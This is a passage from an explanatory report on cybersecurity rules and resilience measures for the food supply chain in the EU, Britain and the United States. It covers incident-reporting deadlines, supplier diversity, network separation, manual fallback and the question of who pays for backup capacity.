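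Supermarkets are exempt as retailers, but many chains also own factories or sell to independent shopkeepers, and those activities can bring them under the rules. In a group like Intermarché, the company that runs the warehouses probably counts as a wholesaler, while the owner of a single shop does not, even though the freezers are in the shop. Governments can also designate companies as critical under a companion directive. According to a recital reproduced by Lexaris, in the food sector they should choose only companies in logistics, wholesale and large-scale processing, so they are more likely to designate a large cold store than a supermarket.

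The Cyber Resilience Act covers the makers of products that contain software and can connect to a network. They will have to sell these products with secure default settings and normally provide security updates for at least five years. Most of the requirements apply only to products sold from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, however, a maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to report it within 24 hours, even if the product has been on sale for years.

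### Britain: a bill without food

Britain's existing rules cover services such as energy, water, transport and health. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add data centres and managed service providers (companies that run computer systems for other firms). It has the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines as NIS2, and would also require service providers to inform any customers an incident had probably harmed. The bill is not yet law. The House of Commons passed it on 16 June 2026 (Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the votes), and the Lords then amended it. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that the Commons considered those amendments on 24 November and that the Lords are due to return to them on 7 December.

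Kanishka Narayan, the minister in charge of the bill in the Commons, told MPs in June that Britain has about 20,000 small and medium-sized food manufacturers and that the government preferred lighter measures "given the lack of a single point of failure" (Hansard, 2026). In February, he had also pointed to competition and alternative supplies (TheyWorkForYou, *Examination of Witness*, 2026).

Most towns have competing supermarkets. But the number of manufacturers is a poor measure of the risk from a single point of failure, because it doesn't show how many of them, or of the shops they supply, use the same ordering software or freezer controllers.

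The bill might still cover some of that shared software. A company that runs warehouse systems for grocers, as Blue Yonder did for Morrisons, could count as a managed service provider and have legal duties even though its customers had none. Narayan also told MPs that the bill would let the government order a regulated company to stop using an AI model on national security grounds. A supermarket is not a regulated company, so the government could not use this power to stop it using an AI ordering agent.

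According to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Matt Western, who chairs Parliament's joint committee on national security strategy, proposed extending the bill to the food supply chain, except for its smaller businesses. He also proposed limiting how many customers in one sector a managed service provider could serve. MPs did not vote on either proposal.

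The limit would involve a trade-off. Suppose ten grocers use one provider that has a 2% chance of a serious outage in a given year. If a limit splits them evenly between two equally reliable, independent providers, the chance that all ten lose service in the same year falls from 2% to 0.04%, but the chance that at least five do rises from 2% to about 4%. This trade-off is good for shoppers if the unaffected grocers can cover for the others, but worse if the smaller providers have weaker security than the large one.

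*British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reported that a House of Lords committee in November also called for wider rules. For now, British food retailers have a voluntary pledge, which nobody enforces, to discuss cybersecurity at board level, use a government warning service and encourage suppliers to get a basic security certificate. Marks & Spencer was among the first 60 signatories but the Co-op was not, according to SC Media's *UK government launches Cyber Resilience Pledge with M&S and Capita signing up* (2026).

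### The United States: reports and exercises

In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical industries, including food and agriculture. Under the draft rule that the cybersecurity agency CISA published in 2024, companies above a certain size would have to report serious attacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA has moved its target for finishing the rule from October 2025 to May 2026, and companies don't have to report until a final rule takes effect. Since December 2023, companies listed on the stock market have also had to tell investors about an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. This requirement covers UNFI but not most grain cooperatives, because they are not listed.

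The Farm and Food Cybersecurity Act, a 2025 bill, would require the Department of Agriculture to run a yearly exercise for five years and report on the risks every two years. PolicyRisk's *Farm and Food Cybersecurity Act of 2025* puts its budget at $1 million a year, about five times what Crystal Valley alone spent on new security after its attack. The bill does not appear to have become law, but Congress could attach it to the next farm bill, the large agricultural law it renews every few years. The House passed its version of the farm bill on 30 April 2026 and a Senate committee acted on 16 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Farm Bill* (2026).

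### Would the rules have changed anything?

Of these rules, only the Cyber Resilience Act deals directly with the fault in the supermarket freezers, and its main requirements start 14 months after the French attack. Danfoss probably falls under NIS2 as a manufacturer of machinery and electronics, but NIS2 protects the manufacturer's own network, not the controllers in its customers' shops. In Britain, the bill could cover a refrigeration maker as a "critical supplier" only if the maker supplied an essential service, which would include a hospital but not a supermarket.

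The Cyber Resilience Act will also take effect slowly. If controllers last 15 years and shops replace them at a steady rate, only about a fifth of those in use at the end of 2030 will have been sold under the new rules. Shops will still be able to skip updates or connect controllers directly to the internet.

The new duty to report exploited flaws could have helped between the French attack in October and the second wave in November, but many owners outside France had not reacted even to news of the French losses. One part of the Finnish law fits this problem better, because it requires companies to give the authorities their fixed internet addresses so that the national response team can look for exposed equipment and tell the owner. Shops are exempt from this too, and the Finnish Food Authority does not want addresses that change often, which are common on ordinary broadband.

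A European cooperative as large as Crystal Valley would easily meet the size threshold in NIS2. But the law leaves out grain storage and feed mills, where Crystal Valley had the most trouble. The cooperative might still fall under the law as a wholesaler if it sold wheat to flour millers, or as a distributor of chemicals if it sold fertiliser. It would then need a recovery plan. Such a plan could have helped Crystal Valley, whose recovery server was unfinished when the attackers struck.

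The American rules would at most have required Crystal Valley to report the attack afterwards. Such a report does little for the victim but may help other businesses. When ransomware spread from a business software company to several cooperatives in July 2021, a prompt report could have given the company's other customers time to disconnect.

### Separate networks and local control

Most companies can start by putting the computers that run freezers, dryers and conveyors on a separate network, with a guarded link to the office and no direct link to the internet. An intruder who gets in through an office email will then find it harder to reach the machines. *Cybersecurity and Food-System Resilience in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a short article by Daigle and Odd from Carleton University, reports that in 2025 someone remotely changed the temperature and humidity settings of a Canadian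 grain-drying silo that was open to the internet.

A single shop may need only a technician's visit and a protected connection for remote repairs, while a factory full of old machines may need months of work. Crystal Valley's new security measures together cost about 0.03% of a year's sales.

The freezer attacks are good evidence for separating networks, since the attackers apparently found their targets by searching the internet. However, separate networks do not keep a plant open if it needs information from the office. In May 2021, ransomware locked the business computers of the company that operates Colonial Pipeline, the largest fuel pipeline in the United States. The company shut the pipeline for five days, although there was no sign that the attackers had reached its controls. A warehouse with working conveyors but no list of orders would have the same problem.

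Local control means a machine keeps running on its last good settings when its connection fails. Most freezers already do this, so it costs little, and it protects food from an outage at a network or software provider. It does not protect against a harmful command sent over a working connection. For that, the equipment needs limits that nobody can change remotely, such as a maximum temperature and a maximum defrost time. A separate switch that cuts off the heater is safer than a limit in the controller's software, because someone who has taken over the controller may be able to remove the software limit.

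An independent alarm detects problems that the other two measures miss, including false readings from the controller. Suppose separate thermometers that can call a manager's phone cost a shop €500 a year (an invented price). At €67,000 a shop, the higher estimate of the French losses, they would pay for themselves by saving the food once in 134 years. Ordinary breakdowns are far more frequent. The best evidence that such alarms work comes from the French blood service.

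### Working on paper, and practising it

Manual fallback limits the damage from a long loss of office systems, whatever the cause. It mainly requires staff time and a fresh printout, perhaps every night, of stock, orders and customers' addresses. It kept Crystal Valley's elevators open. It also helped on a larger scale at the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro, which ransomware hit in March 2019. The company's smelters kept working close to normally with more manual labour, while output at the division that makes shaped aluminium products fell to about half at first. Some retired workers came back to help because they remembered how to do the work without computers.

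These cases show that paper can work as a fallback, but not how much better capable people do with practice than by improvising. The argument for drills is mostly common sense, because a drill can reveal that the printer is on the same network as everything else, or that only one person knows how to release a lorry.

The timing of a drill affects how much it disrupts work and how much staff learn from it. In the earlier example of a grain elevator, a drill in January would delay hardly anyone, but staff would learn little about how they would cope at harvest. A cooperative could instead go without its computers for one busy hour in autumn, which would cause a queue of four lorries.

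National exercises, like those in the American bill, test whether officials and companies can reach each other and agree on who gets help first, but they don't train workers to pick groceries from a paper list.

### Updates in stages

A software maker can limit the damage from an honest mistake by sending an update to a few customers and waiting before releasing it to the rest. CrowdStrike's faulty update in July 2024 crashed 8.5 million computers. If the company had sent it to only 1% of them and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed. CrowdStrike has since adopted staged releases for this kind of update.

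The main drawback of staging updates is delay. If an update closes a flaw that attackers are already using, most customers stay exposed while they wait for it. For an urgent fix, a few hours may be long enough to catch a crash. A routine change to warehouse software can wait a week, and should probably not go out just before Christmas. Staging would not have protected the French freezers, because most of their owners had not installed fixes that were already a year old.

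### Do diverse suppliers protect a city?

A shop with two wholesalers can order more from one when the other fails, but it may lose a volume discount and has to maintain two accounts. The best-known statistical evidence for spreading purchases comes from a study of cities, *Supply chain diversity buffers cities against food shocks* (Gomez, Mejia and colleagues, 2021). The study used American freight records for 2012 to 2015, when drought damaged crops and herds in much of the country, to estimate the yearly amounts and origins of the crops, live animals, animal feed and meat that each of 284 cities received.

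They scored each supplying area by how much it differed from the city in five respects: location, climate, how urban it was, its main product, and which trading cluster it belonged to. They then sorted suppliers into 15 groups by their average difference from the city and calculated

$$D = -\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{15} Y_k \ln Y_k}{\ln 15}$$

where $Y_k$ is the share of the city's supply that comes from group *k*. If everything comes from one group, D is 0. Equal shares from two groups give 0.26, and equal shares from eight give 0.77. A city with a hundred suppliers that all fell into the same group would still score 0.

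Gomez and colleagues counted a shock when a year's supply of one kind of goods fell a certain percentage below the city's four-year average. In the least diverse sixth of cases, about one in four had a shortfall of more than 15%. The rate was one in 8 and one in 14 in the middle groups. Only one of the 202 cases in the most diverse group had such a shortfall, so a curve fitted to all the groups is a safer guide. On that curve, raising diversity (D) from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts the probability from 25% to 5%.

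The article treats the 25% and 5% probabilities as annual, and so describes a "four-year" and a "twenty-year" shock, but the method takes each city's worst year out of four. If the years were independent, a 25% chance over four years would be about 7% a year, or once in 14 years, and a 5% chance would be about once in 78 years. The more diverse city still does about five times better.

The study is less informative about cyberattacks, although Gomez and colleagues argue that their result holds in principle for any hazard. Most of the shocks they observed came from drought, which suppliers in different climates obviously help protect against. Annual figures also hide short failures. UNFI lost four to five days of sales in 2025, or a little over 1% of a year's sales, which is less than the smallest shock in the study (3%). The data also leave out most of what a grocer sells, and much of the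 feed and livestock in the data goes to farms and slaughterhouses. None of the five measures of difference records whether two suppliers use the same software.

### When the suppliers share software

Two suppliers can easily receive the same faulty software update, even if they are a thousand miles apart and unlikely to suffer the same drought. Suppose each of a shop's suppliers has a 2% chance of failing in a given month. The table compares suppliers that fail independently with suppliers for which a tenth of that risk comes from software they all use, as in the earlier example of ten processors.

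| Number of suppliers | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with shared software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 0.23% |
| 3 | 0.0008% | 0.20% |

A second supplier is well worth having in either case. If the suppliers share software, a third adds almost nothing, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from a fault in that software. The shop would do better to look for a second supplier that uses different software or can take orders by telephone.

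To do that, it has to know what software its suppliers use, and often it doesn't. Daigle and Odd want the Canadian government to map the digital dependencies that farms and food companies share. They also propose a national centre for agricultural cybersecurity, security standards for companies that sell technology to farmers, and exercises in keeping essential work going when digital systems fail. They argue that most farms cannot judge the security of the services they depend on, so advice to individual farmers is useful but not enough.

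The map is probably the most useful of the four, because companies cannot easily make it for themselves. A regulator could start by asking the 20 largest processors, wholesalers and grocers which products they use for ordering, warehousing and refrigeration, and how long they could work without each one. The answers would help an attacker, so the government would have to keep them secret, but it could still tell a company privately that its main supplier and its backup depend on the same program.

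### Who should pay?

Spare capacity costs a company money every year, while much of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a wholesaler could keep extra workers and a paper system ready for £3 million a year. Without them, an outage once in 20 years would cost the wholesaler £40 million and its customers another £60 million. The backup would save the wholesaler an average of £2 million a year, which is less than it costs, so the wholesaler sensibly declines. But it would save the wholesaler and its customers a combined £5 million a year, so the money would be well spent.

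Large retailers can pay for this themselves, by choosing a more reliable wholesaler at a slightly higher price or by writing compensation into the contract. Some economists would say the same of customers in general, but a village shop has less bargaining power and cannot inspect a wholesaler's backups. Insurers might inspect them instead, and Gomez and colleagues suggest that insurers charge more where the risk of a shock is higher. But a policy like UNFI's covers the wholesaler's losses, not the shop's, so the insurer has little reason to charge for harm to the shop.

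Regulation spreads the cost of resilience more evenly among grocers. If one grocer with a profit margin of 2.1% spends an extra 0.2% of its sales on resilience, it loses about a tenth of its profit while its rivals lose nothing. If the law requires all grocers to spend the same share, they can pass the cost on to customers, adding 20p to a £100 shop. This would affect poorer households most, since they spend a larger share of their income on food.

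Public money avoids this, but taxpayers may reasonably object to buying backups for a profitable company, and a company that expects a rescue may prepare less. The losses at Marks & Spencer and the Co-op show that companies already have strong reasons to protect their trade. Separate networks, alarms and staged updates cost little compared with such losses, so it seems fair to require companies to pay for them.

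Public money is better spent on idle capacity, because the owner may gain little from keeping it. Britain already pays power stations to be available when electricity is short, and adds the cost to energy bills. A government could pay hauliers and wholesalers in the same way to keep some lorries and workers ready, starting with islands and other places that have only one food shop. It would first need to check that the backup wholesaler did not use the same warehouse software as the one it would replace.
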